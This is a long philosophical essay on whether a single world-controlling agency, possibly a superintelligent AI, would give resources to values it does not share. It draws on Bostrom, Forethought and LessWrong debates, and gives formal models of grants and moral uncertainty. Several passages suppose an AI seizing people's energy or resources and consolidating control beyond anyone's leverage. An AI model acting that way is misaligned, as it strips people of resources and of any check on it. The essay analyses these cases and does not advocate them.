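# Would a single world-controlling agency set aside resources for values it does not share?

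## One controller and no one left to bargain with

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) wrote that such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Writers on the long-term future use the concept to consider what would happen if one agency held power over a whole civilization.

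A singleton decides how all the matter and energy within its reach is used, and people who want something different can't overrule it or bargain with it. So it would devote resources to values other than its own only if it had its own reason to.

### What counts as a controller

The definition leaves open who holds the power. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine and a "transcending upload", a biological mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent. He also counts looser arrangements, such as a population whose members all come to accept the same goals. A moral code that tells its followers to favour one another might qualify too, once people no longer gain by resisting it. A singleton can contain a great variety of independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom thought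 it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form one.

The definition also leaves open whether the singleton's values are good. Bostrom sees a singleton's main attraction as its potential to solve coordination problems such as arms races, but he worries most that it might turn out bad. When one state among many stagnates, rivals overtake it, some of its people emigrate, and more successful neighbours serve as a model for reform. None of this would correct a bad singleton, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

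A "controller" here is a single world-controlling agency, whether it is a state, a person, an AI or a coalition. Other parties have leverage over it if they can make it better or worse off by its own standards, and consolidation is the point after which nobody has any leverage. In a world republic, a faction that can swing an election has leverage, so the government has to bargain with it, but a permanent minority whose votes never change a result has none, and neither do beings without a vote.

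### Whose values, and which of them are correct

A value system is a view of what is worth bringing about, definite enough to rank different uses of resources. Total utilitarianism, which ranks futures by the sum of wellbeing in them, is one example, and an environmentalism that puts intact ecosystems first is another. Minority values are those that the controller does not hold and whose holders can neither compel it to act nor offer it anything in return. The number of holders does not matter, so under a dictator who cares only about monuments, the values of nearly all humanity are minority values. A grant consists of the resources the controller devotes to a value system it does not share, whether it hands them over or spends them itself.

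Some minority values may also be correct, in either of two senses. If there are moral truths, the correct values are the true ones, and anyone who disagrees is mistaken. If there are none, the values that are correct by a person's own standard are those she would endorse after ideal reflection, which may differ from the ones she has now. In that case, two people can each regard the other's values as incorrect without either having made an error.

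The problem would largely disappear if reflection led everyone, including the controller, to the same values. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), report that a surprising number of early readers believed something like this, and so gave even a global dictatorship a good chance of producing a mostly great future. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt it, whether or not moral truths exist. If they do exist, the true view would probably strike most people as alien. A ruler might learn it and feel no motivation to act on it, or might avoid learning it for fear of being motivated. If no moral truths exist, ethics leaves too many choices open for people reflecting separately to end up agreeing. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still differ over which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.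 MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value, so a difference of that size could make either person lose nearly all of what they value.

They treat convergence, even among humans, AIs and aliens, as a real possibility, and a controller could happen to have the correct values. But someone who expects to disagree with the controller needs another way to secure resources for their own values.

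### How a minority gets what it wants by trading

When many parties hold power, a minority with the correct view can trade for what it wants without persuading anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. Although he has only a small fraction of the world's wealth, he may acquire most of the coins, because most collectors would rather have his money. Moral trade applies the same logic to people who want to improve the world. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about reducing litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world is better as a result.

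The gains from trade could be enormous on a cosmic scale. Suppose most people have common-sense moral views and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia, the utilitarians take all the other accessible galaxies, and each group gets a future close to the best possible by its own standards. In his summary of the essay, Will MacAskill gives a more modest example in which environmentalists control the Earth and utilitarians spread to distant galaxies. Groups might also trade on differences in patience or attitude to risk, and superintelligent advisers could draft contracts that nobody can break. The minority can be tiny; the essay considers fractions down to roughly one person in a million.

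The gains from trade shrink when both sides have linear values, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much to them, and threats could wipe out the gains. MacAskill still thinks partial agreement plus trade is the most likely way to get close to the best future. He guesses that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5–10% of what it could be.

All of these bargains start from a division of property. In the galaxies example, suppose the utilitarians begin with 1% of everything, including 1% of the Milky Way. The majority wants their share of the Milky Way and has little use for remote galaxies, so it will give up a great many of them in exchange. Now suppose the majority's government is a controller that already owns everything. It would still lose little by giving away remote galaxies, but the utilitarians have no piece of the Milky Way to offer in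 return. If they refuse to agree to anything, the controller keeps everything, and no deal could leave it better off than that unless it already cared about what the utilitarians want.

The Forethought essay makes a more general version of this point, that the outcome of any bargain depends sensitively on how power is distributed and on what happens if no agreement is reached. But MacAskill and Moorhouse list concentration of power as a blocker to trade for a different reason, which is that the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them holds the correct view. The two problems make each other worse, because people with the correct values who are outside the ruling group also have nothing to bargain with.

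### Whether the weak can always trade

One reply is that the weak always have something to sell, if only their labour. This relies on the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which explains why a country gains from trade even with a partner that is better at producing everything. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gives an example. Freedonia needs 6 hours to produce 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to produce 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50.

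But in the time Freedonia takes to make one hotdog, it could make 2.25 buns, whereas Sylvania could make only 1.5. Sylvania should therefore specialise in hotdogs. If it makes 45 and swaps 15 of them for 30 Freedonian buns, both countries eat the same as before, and Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

The arithmetic of comparative advantage is right, but it compares trade only with each side keeping to itself. A LessWrong post, *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, describes another alternative, in which the dictator of England conquers Portugal. He would still divide the production of cloth and wine efficiently between the two countries, since Ricardo's reasoning about output still holds. But whether the Portuguese benefit would depend on his preferences, and the same would be true of people under a single controller.

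Another post, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, uses a numerical example to compare what an AI gains by trading with what it gains by seizing resources. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, both gain, because she uses half as much energy per hamburger and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules she used to make one. It saves 10 joules by trading and gains 10,000 by seizing her energy supply, so trade protects her only if something else already prevents the seizure.

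Secure property would not guarantee a living either. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage identifies who should do which task, but not what anyone earns for it. Wages can fall below subsistence. Horses kept some uses after the car arrived, but their population has still fallen by 40% worldwide since 1890, and by 90% in Europe.

Economists who defend the principle have a reasonable answer for ordinary economies. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* (2026) argues that computing power is scarce, so machines have to specialise, and people keep the work that depends on judgment and physical presence. This answer is weaker where people and machines compete for the same input. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes a defender who concedes that AI owners might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food, though he expects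 that governments would step in. Under a single controller there is no separate government to step in, so the outcome depends on what the controller wants rather than on economics.

A more interesting defence appears in the comments on Simon Lermen's post *Comparative advantage and AI*. One commenter argues that failures of coordination usually prevent trade, and that differences in power matter less than people think. In the commenter's example, humans would happily supply mosquitoes with stored blood if the mosquitoes agreed to stop biting, since this would take fewer resources than eradicating them, but mosquitoes cannot make agreements. This is a fair correction to the idea that the strong never deal with the weak, but the mosquitoes have leverage because they bite and are very hard to exterminate. As another commenter noticed, humans would have no reason to give them anything if they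 did not bite.

### Seventy-seven dollars' worth of sunlight

Even if the powerless have nothing to sell, they might still hope that their needs are too small to be worth denying. Yudkowsky wrote his essay to argue against a version of this hope that he found among "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who favour rapid technological progress. They argued that the solar system is so large that superintelligent machines would leave the Earth alone.

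Yudkowsky accepts that the machines would have to give up very little to spare the Earth's sunlight. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky. If machines enclosed the Sun in a shell of solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth's daylight would mean giving up that fraction of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of $170 billion, the fortune Yudkowsky attributes to the businessman Bernard Arnault, is about $77. Arnault can afford to give a stranger $77, but that is no reason to expect him to do it. He could give the money away "if he wanted to", and Yudkowsky thinks the outcome depends almost entirely on that condition.

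Giving at random would not help much. Arnault would run out of money before paying for three billion things at $77 each, and far more than three billion things cost $77. If the controller does care about people, the size of the solar system hardly matters, because eight billion human bodies at 100 watts each use 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

A controller with modest appetites would leave some resources unused, but it may still forbid others to settle a galaxy it has no use for, for instance because settlers could become rivals. Yudkowsky thinks such modest appetites are unlikely in a superintelligence, because it would want more energy if even one of its many goals could always be served a little better with a little more. He sketches this claim more than he proves it, and it applies less obviously to a human ruler or a world republic.

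The most obvious objection in the LessWrong discussion of *The Sun is big* is that Arnault does give money away, about $100 million by one commenter's estimate, so a prediction that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. But he chooses the causes. Another commenter mentioned the rebuilding of Notre-Dame and French food kitchens, and those gifts don't fund a stranger's unrelated project.

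Some readers thought the analogy unfair because humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, which is a more sympathetic request than a demand for cash and one that fewer parties could make. Prior possession helps only if the controller respects it, however, and the reply in the thread was that humans have driven many species to extinction and set aside mainly low-value land for the rest.

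Others complained that the essay never compares the drawbacks of trade with those of violence. People fight back, laws and norms restrain violence, and an agent that preys on others loses the trust of those it still has to deal with. These are serious reasons to avoid violence while power is contested, and they might even prevent any controller from emerging. But each is a form of leverage that others hold over the agent, so none of them applies once a single agent has consolidated control.

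The strongest objection, which some commenters associated with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that a controller might care about people very slightly, and that this could be enough when it would have to give up so little. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's narrow point, as some simple algebra shows. Let *C* be what the controller loses by making a grant, measured by its own values, *B* the benefit measured by the values of the recipient, and *w* the weight the controller gives to the recipient's values. The controller makes the grant when *wB* is greater than *C*. If *w* is zero, it rejects any grant with a positive *C*, but if *w* is even slightly above zero, a small enough *C* can make the grant worthwhile.

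So even if the controller would give up little by setting resources aside, it still needs a motive to do so. A weak motive has more effect when little is given up. Five things could raise *w* above zero: the controller's uncertainty about which moral view is right, benevolence toward those who can offer nothing in return, a pluralism that favours leaving room for different values, reciprocity with observers elsewhere in the cosmos, and promises the controller made before consolidation.

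## How much a grant costs and what it is worth

A controller that gives some weight to a minority's values still has to decide how much to grant. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let all the resources within reach add up to 1, and suppose the controller grants a share *x* and keeps 1 − *x*. The function *u* measures how well the controller's own values do with what it keeps, and *v* measures how well the minority's values do with the grant. As before, *w* is the weight on the minority's values, and the controller puts the remaining 1 − *w* on its own. It then chooses *x* to maximize

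(1 − *w*) · *u*(1 − *x*) + *w* · *v*(*x*)

The controller keeps adding to the grant as long as the next unit raises the second term by more than it lowers the first. With the same weight of one in a million, the minority could get nothing or nearly everything, depending on the shapes of *u* and *v*.

### Linear, logarithmic and satiable values

Suppose both sides have linear values and are equally productive, meaning that each gets the same value from a unit of resources. Then *u*(1 − *x*) = 1 − *x* and *v*(*x*) = *x*, and the controller's total is

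(1 − *w*)(1 − *x*) + *wx* = (1 − *w*) − (1 − 2*w*)*x*

If *w* is below one half, every unit granted lowers the total, so the controller grants nothing. Above one half, it grants everything. Even a weight of 49% gets the minority nothing, because neither side has diminishing returns, so the first unit granted lowers the total as much as the last.

Now suppose both sides have logarithmic values, so that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. With *u* = ln(1 − *x*) and *v* = ln *x*, the next unit of resources adds (1 − *w*)/(1 − *x*) of weighted value if it goes to the controller and *w*/*x* if it goes to the minority. These are equal when *x* = *w*, so a minority with a weight of 1% gets 1% of the resources. A minority with any positive weight gets something, because the value of giving it another unit grows without limit as its share approaches zero.

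The most hopeful case for a minority with very little weight is a linear controller and satiable minority values. Let *v*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + *k*), where *k* is the share of all resources that would satisfy the minority halfway. Another unit is worth 1 − *w* to the controller if it keeps it and *wk*/(*x* + *k*)² if it grants it. Setting the two equal gives

*x* = √(*wk*/(1 − *w*)) − *k*

If *w* = 10⁻⁶ and *k* = 10⁻¹², the square root is about 10⁻⁹, and subtracting *k* leaves a grant of 0.999 × 10⁻⁹, or about one billionth of everything. The minority achieves 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ divided by 10⁻⁹, or 99.9% of its maximum, while the controller gives up about a billionth of its own maximum. If the minority's values were linear in resources, the same grant would achieve only about a billionth of their maximum, and a controller with linear values that gave them so little weight wouldn't grant even that.

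If instead the controller is satiable and the minority is linear, then with the same *w* and *k* the controller keeps about a thousandth of all resources and grants the rest. This is the case of the majority that wants only the Milky Way, except that the majority now gives away the other galaxies because it cares slightly about what happens there.

| Controller's values | Minority's values | Grant when *w* = 10⁻⁶ | Share of the minority's maximum |
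|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | Nothing | 0% |
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | One millionth | No percentage, since logarithmic value has no floor |
| Linear | Satiable, *k* = 10⁻¹² | About one billionth | 99.9% |
| Satiable, *k* = 10⁻¹² | Linear | About 99.9% | About 99.9% |

A satiable minority can do well with a weight far below one in a million, but not with an arbitrarily small one. If *k* is 10⁻¹², a weight of 10⁻¹⁰ gets it 90% of its maximum and a weight of 4 × 10⁻¹² gets it half. A weight of 10⁻¹² gets it nothing, because even the first unit is worth more to the controller.

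Yudkowsky argues that a rich man who gave $77 to everything would run out of money. A similar limit applies to a linear controller. Suppose it divides a total weight of 1% equally among a million satiable value systems, each with *k* = 10⁻¹². Each reaches about 99% of its maximum, and together they use about 0.01% of all resources. If the controller instead spreads the same 1% over a trillion such systems, each has a weight of 10⁻¹⁴ and none gets anything. So the controller can satisfy a great many minority value systems, but only if it cares about them in particular rather than about every conceivable goal equally.

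### Bounded and unbounded views

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse examine which moral views are satiable. They measure value by gambles. The best achievable future is more than twice as good as another future if a coin flip between the best future and extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. A view is bounded if no possible world could exceed some fixed amount of value, and unbounded otherwise.

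Among unbounded views, Forethought takes the linear ones most seriously, with total utilitarianism as the standard example. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on a linear view an ideal society filling the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible. A grant of one billionth of those galaxies would be 20 galaxies, which could do an enormous amount of good in absolute terms but would be tiny compared with what the controller kept. Forethought also argues that the best uses of resources probably produce far more value per unit than nearly all the others, so a grant spent slightly wrongly could be worth even less.

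In what MacAskill and Moorhouse call common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. The Earth is a natural paradise, and animals suffer very little. This future needs roughly one solar system, out of some 10²² stars within reach. For someone who thinks it would be half as good as a future can get, *k* is about 10⁻²². The *k* of 10⁻¹² in the example above corresponds to ten billion stars, so it already allows for tastes that require a lot of resources.

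On linear views, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia, which many people find hard to accept. This is one reason to think that value has an upper bound, but a bound alone does not make a view satiable. If the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of alien civilisations, then anything our civilisation does adds little to a huge total. Over such a small range, the value curve is almost straight, even if it eventually flattens out. In the model, *k* might be 1,000, meaning that halfway satisfaction would take a thousand times everything within reach. A billionth of the resources would then achieve about a billionth of what the minority could get.

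A view that puts an upper bound on value is satiable in practice only if the bound is low and applies to the difference our civilisation makes. MacAskill and Moorhouse see serious problems with views of this kind. Such a view can rank one option above another even when the second is at least as likely to reach any given level of total value.

How the view adds up good and bad things also matters. Suppose it counts them separately, with a cap on each, and one solar system's worth of either is enough to get halfway to its cap. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars would then fall short of half the achievable value if one part in 10²² of it were bad. People with this view could run their own star systems perfectly and still lose most of what they care about because of what the controller did elsewhere. They would gain more from the controller avoiding what they consider bad than from any amount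 of territory, but the model leaves this out because *v* depends only on the size of the grant.

If goods can cancel out bads before the bound applies, the view is satiable. Forethought considers this a narrow and rather implausible family of views, but its argument is about which values are correct and is weak evidence of which values people hold. Someone may be content with common-sense utopia without having a defensible theory of why. Still, if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, the values a controller could most easily satisfy with a grant are unlikely to be the correct ones.

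In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought nevertheless recommends aiming for a future that is near-best by the standards of many easily satiable views, because this could take only a small fraction of all resources.

### How the scale of value changes the result

The model gives *u* and *v* the same maximum, so the best outcome for a satiable view counts as much as the best outcome for a linear one. A controller may reject this. Suppose it thinks complete success for a satiable view matters about as much as one well-used galaxy, and 20 billion well-used galaxies matter 20 billion times as much. A weight of one in a million is then equivalent to a weight of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If *k* is 10⁻¹², the minority gets nothing. A minority that needs only a solar system, with a *k* of 10⁻²², would still get about 700 stars and more than 99.8% of its maximum.

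Forethought makes a good argument against the equal scale. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had believed. A person who fixed the best achievable future at the same value on every view would then have had to cut the weight she gave to an unbounded view by a factor of a billion, which seems absurd. MacAskill and Moorhouse tentatively conclude that more is at stake on unbounded views, but stress how unsettled such comparisons are. In a footnote to the collected essays, *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) accepts that the importance of satisfying the satiable views depends on the choice of scale.

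The assumption that both sides are equally productive raises the same issue. If the minority's values get *r* times as much from each unit as the controller's, on some common scale, a linear controller grants them everything once *rw* exceeds 1 − *w*. If the weight *w* is one in a million, *r* would have to be about a million. Such ratios may be plausible. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that minds running on computers could, for several independent reasons, benefit vastly more than humans from the same resources. A controller that measured everyone's welfare in the same units might therefore give such minds a great deal even if it cared very little about each unit of their welfare.

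### Why wealth may make agents linear

An agent can have satiable and linear preferences at the same time, and its wealth affects which of them it acts on. MacAskill represents such a person with the function *U* = *f*(*c*) + *a*, where *c* is what she spends on herself and *a* is what she spends on altruistic causes. Each extra unit of *c* adds less than the one before, while each unit of *a* adds 1. If *f*(*c*) is 100 ln *c*, another unit spent on herself adds 100/*c*, which falls to 1 when *c* reaches 100, so she spends her first 100 units on herself and the rest on altruistic causes. With 50 units she gives nothing, with 1,000 she gives 90%, and with a million she gives 99.99%. Her preferences are the same throughout, but someone who knew her only when she was poor would have thought they were all satiable.

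Forethought expects that decision-makers after highly advanced AI arrives could be millions or billions of times richer than people today. If so, most of their resources would go to the preferences with the most slowly diminishing returns. Those preferences need not be altruistic. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or keep wanting more galaxies to collect or more shrines to themselves. People who think hard about ethics with the help of superintelligent advisers may also become more likely to adopt linear views that count the distant future as much as the present. MacAskill and Moorhouse present this as plausible but don't argue for it at length.

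The behaviour of today's billionaires only weakly supports the idea that wealth leads to altruism. They own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. MacAskill adds that they reinvest most of their income, so philanthropy may be 20–50% of what they spend. Much of the reinvested money could still go to a cause later, or it could go towards a larger fortune for its own sake.

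A controller that becomes linear as it grows richer gives nothing to linear minorities at any weight below one half. Satiable minorities can still do well, but a minority's members may also become linear as they grow richer. Forethought notes that people with such preferences might get most of what they want from a bargain struck today, but would be much harder to satisfy once they are very rich, because they would want more of everything.

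### Whether human values are satiable

Economics textbooks often assume that human wants are unlimited. Bain and Bongiorno tested this in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (2022) by asking 7,860 people on six continents how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. The options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the respondent the richest person in the world. Fewer than 25% chose $100 billion, and most people wanted $10 million or less, according to the researchers in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, published by CUSP, a British research centre on sustainable prosperity.

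Economists replied that other evidence shows that wants are insatiable. They cited work by Richard Easterlin and colleagues, who had used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 to suggest that new wants replace satisfied ones as incomes rise. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno examined the full dataset of 11,865 people and objected that the earlier conclusion rested on highly selective subsets of it.

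The 33-country survey is decent evidence that most people have limited material ambitions for their own lives. It is much weaker evidence of what they would want for the world, because a person who needs only $10 million may still think that a billion happy planets are better than one. Respondents were also presumably imagining goods that exist now. The minority who picked the top option may be overrepresented among people who try to take control of a civilisation, though the survey can't show whether they are.

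The last doubt about new goods comes up in the debate over digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a future in which humans get only part of all resources might be 90% as good for humans as one in which they get everything. *Questions about and Objections to "Sharing the World with Digital Minds"*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, says they do not spell out the argument. Presumably they think that further resources add little once everyone has a very high standard of living. But in an earlier paper, "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom himself raised the possibility that an advanced civilisation might invent ways of reaching extremely high wellbeing that use enormous amounts of resources, in which case people would go on benefiting from more. Both this suggestion and the 90% figure are tentative.

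People's values after reflection may also depend on facts about ethics that nobody knows yet. MacAskill expects his own to be large in scale if humans, aliens and AIs would all tend to converge, and closer to today's common sense if there is almost no convergence. It seems safest to assume that any large population contains both kinds of values, and that a small grant would almost completely satisfy many people's values but do very little to satisfy other people's.

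### Habit, spite, fixed costs and growth

The model assumes that the controller maximizes a weighted sum, which economists call Becker altruism. Real donors do not seem to behave this way. Friedman's *More on Altruism* describes an argument by Howard Margolis about someone who earns $100,000 and gives $10,000 to the Red Cross. A Becker altruist gives until a dollar is worth the same to her whether she keeps it or gives it away. If she then gets a $10,000 raise, she should give away nearly all of it, because the Red Cross is so large that another $10,000 hardly changes how much good a further dollar does there. Most people would keep much of the raise. A human ruler who gave a customary tenth would treat linear minorities far better than the model predicts, but an AI that maximized more strictly might not.

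Spite could remove the grant altogether. If the controller slightly dislikes seeing the minority satisfied, and this dislike has weight *s*, the minority's net weight is *w* − *s*. When *w* is one in a million, a dislike of two in a million reduces the grant to zero and gives the controller a reason to spend resources on frustrating the minority. Even if a controller would probably care about the minority at least a tiny bit, the grant also depends on how likely it is to resent them a tiny bit. Competition for status is less of a threat. A controller that wants more galaxy-sized artworks than anyone else loses somewhat more from each galaxy it grants, but it can give up a billionth of its resources and remain far ahead.

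Fixed costs, such as working out what the minority wants and checking that the recipients stay harmless, do not depend on the size of the grant. In the example with a weight of one in a million, the grant adds just under 10⁻⁶ to the controller's total and subtracts 10⁻⁹. The controller would therefore accept fixed costs of up to nearly a millionth of all resources, which is about a thousand times the grant and enough for a lot of administration. At a weight of 10⁻¹⁰ the limit falls to about 8 × 10⁻¹¹, which is still several times the grant.

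A grant could be a larger sacrifice while the controller is still growing. The Earth is a negligible share of the reachable universe, but it could be most of what the controller has at the start. If the controller's resources grow by repeated doubling, setting aside half of them at the beginning delays everything by one doubling, and a tenth delays it by about 0.15 of a doubling. A patient controller with no rivals might not mind the delay, but an impatient one would. A controller that feared losing a race would also mind, because the first wave of settlement could capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available, according to Forethought. The controller could put off the grant until it finished expanding, but this would not help people who need the Earth in the meantime.

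## Moral uncertainty as a reason to share

A controller might give weight to values it does not hold because it suspects they could be right. Someone is morally uncertain when she divides her confidence among several moral views, and her credence in a view is the probability she gives it. A ruler with a 70% credence in one view has 30% left for its rivals, so she might spend some of her resources on things that would matter if one of those views were right.

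Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask what someone should do given her credences in different moral views, whichever view is true. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd tentatively answers that she should do what would be rational for a morally conscientious person, who cares about doing right and cares more about serious wrongs than minor ones. Not every controller would be conscientious. An AI built to maximize some quantity could have accurate credences about ethics and ignore them. Even a conscientious controller might share nothing, depending on the rule it uses to turn credences into decisions.

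### Three views and three rules

Suppose the controller has 70% credence that only flourishing human lives have value (view A), 20% that only simple pleasure in digital minds does (view B), and 10% that only untouched wilderness does (view C). All three views are linear, and the controller has to divide everything within its reach.

The simplest rule is to follow the view with the highest credence, which gives everything to A. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that the result depends on how one counts views. If A is divided into four versions with a credence of 17.5% each, B becomes the favourite, although the controller is still 80% confident that B is wrong. Adding up the credences of all views that recommend the same option fixes this and gives everything to A again. Neither version of the rule accounts for how much is at stake on each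 view.

The most popular rule among philosophers is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an option on a given view is the strength of the moral reasons for it if that view is true. For each option, the controller multiplies its choiceworthiness on each view by the credence in that view, then adds up the results. If a unit of resources does equal good on whichever view favours it, a unit is worth 0.7 when spent on A, 0.2 on B and 0.1 on C, so A gets everything. C gets everything instead if more than seven times as much is at stake on C as on A. At ten times the stakes, for example, a unit spent on C is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. This rule, applied to two views, is the same weighted sum that gave linear minorities nothing below a weight of one half, with credence as the weight.

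Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, examine a rule taken from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. The controller imagines a bargainer for each view and works out what each would gain compared with a "disagreement point", the outcome if they fail to agree. It raises each gain to the power of its credence in that view, multiplies the results together and picks the option with the largest product. If disagreement would leave every bargainer with nothing, and the shares are *a*, *b* and *c*, this is the same as maximizing

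0.7 ln *a* + 0.2 ln *b* + 0.1 ln *c*

Another unit of resources adds 0.7/*a* to the total if it goes to A, 0.2/*b* if it goes to B and 0.1/*c* if it goes to C. The best division makes these three equal, which gives shares of 70%, 20% and 10%. Multiplying the stakes on C by ten adds the constant 0.1 ln 10 to the total, so the best division stays the same.

| Rule | Shares of A, B and C with equal stakes | Shares if the stakes on C are ten times higher |
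|---|---|---|
| Follow the favourite view | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Maximize expected choiceworthiness | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 100% |
| Nash bargaining weighted by credence | 70%, 20%, 10% | 70%, 20%, 10% |

So the same doubts can produce no grant, a substantial grant or a complete surrender to the view the controller thinks least likely.

Satiable views do well under the bargaining rule without getting a share of resources proportional to their credence. Suppose the controller gives 90% credence to a linear view and 10% to a satiable view that reaches half its maximum with a trillionth of all resources. The rule then gives the satiable view about a third of a millionth of all resources, which is enough to reach more than 99.999% of its maximum.

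### Small credences and enormous stakes

Taking the stakes into account is often sensible. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) describes someone with a credence of one third in Kantian ethics and two thirds in utilitarianism, who could lie to avoid a trivial awkwardness. On the Kantian view the lie scores −100 and the truth 10, while on the utilitarian view the lie scores 2 and the truth 1. The truth has an expected score of 4 and the lie −32, so she should tell the truth even though she thinks lying is probably right.

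A view can have stakes so high that it determines the decision at almost any credence, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. A calculation from early online discussion of these rules shows how easily this can happen with a singleton. A person thinks there is a 1% chance that a singleton will form, in which case she expects as much value as from a one-in-five-billion chance of controlling the universe. Otherwise she will own a five-billionth of the solar system. She can work either to raise the chance of a singleton to 1.001% or to make herself a million times richer if none forms. She is 99% confident that her utility grows with the logarithm of the resources she controls, and 1% confident that it grows with their square root. The calculation measures resources in bits of negentropy, a physical limit on useful computation, and assumes 10¹²⁰ bits in the universe and 10⁷⁷ in the solar system.

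On the logarithmic function, getting richer adds about 14 units of expected utility and working on the singleton adds practically nothing. On the square-root function, getting richer adds about 4 × 10³⁶ units and working on the singleton adds about 2 × 10⁴⁵. The last figure is still far larger than the others when multiplied by her 1% credence in the square-root function, so she should work on the singleton. The same would be true if that credence were only 10⁻⁴³. A parliament with 99 delegates for the logarithmic function and one for the square root would choose getting richer.

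A controller with the same credences and the same two functions would give the square-root view all but about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁸ of the universe. This would greatly benefit outsiders whose values grow fastest. But the result assumes that one unit of logarithmic utility equals one unit of square-root utility, and nothing in the functions justifies that. If both scales run from 0 at one bit to 1 at the whole universe, the person in the example should get rich instead.

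There may be no right way to set the scales. Critics of expected choiceworthiness doubt that anyone can compare the wrongness of breaking an absolute prohibition with a loss of total welfare. Its defenders reply that many moral views share a universal scale. If the defenders are right, the controller needs some other protection from fanaticism, and Baker doubts that the usual ones work. Putting an upper bound on value does not help, because a controller with even slight credence in an unbounded view, such as total utilitarianism, can still have its decisions dominated by that view. Views with infinite stakes are a worse problem, because if some give an option infinite positive value and others give it infinite negative value, its expected choiceworthiness is undefined.

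Defenders have also proposed normalization, which rescales the views so that their scores have the same spread. Baker argues that this avoids fanaticism only by making the rule insensitive to stakes. In the three-view example, normalization gives A everything, however much is at stake according to C. This would keep C from dominating the controller's decision, but it would also leave C without a grant.

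### The case for splitting

Newberry and Ord's moral parliament, an idea Bostrom first suggested in 2006, is meant to encourage compromise. Each moral view gets delegates in proportion to the controller's credence in it. The delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions to small groups. But the option with the most votes actually wins, so that an option almost everyone rejects can't win by luck.

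In the three-view example, this procedure leaves the delegates indifferent between agreeing on a 70/20/10 split and leaving the decision to the imagined lottery. On a linear view, a guaranteed 10% of the resources is exactly as good as a 10% chance of everything. B and C get their shares if the delegates agree on the split, but otherwise A gets everything because it has the most votes. Even a slight aversion to risk would lead the delegates to prefer the split.

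Lloyd proposes a more direct route to proportional shares. He imagines a donor with 60% credence in a view that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours future generations. Each view has a representative who owns a share of her money equal to her credence in that view. The representatives may spend their shares, trade them or make contracts. In this case they have nothing to gain from trade, so 60% goes to global health and 40% to future generations.

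Trade helps when the views have different priorities. In another of Lloyd's examples, a person with equal credence in two views has 100 units of a resource to spend now and 100 to spend later. On one view the best thing to buy is available only now, and on the other only later. If each representative spends half the units available in each period, the outcome scores 750 on both views. If one directs all the spending now and the other directs all the spending later, it scores 1,100 on both. A controller could gain in the same way by dividing places or periods among the views it takes seriously, even with no outsider to bargain with.

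In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant develop this into what they call the moral marketplace. They start from the intuition that someone torn between two charities should give to each in proportion to her confidence in the moral views behind them. Their bargaining rule doesn't need a common scale for comparing stakes between moral views, and a view doesn't gain influence by having higher stakes in every decision.

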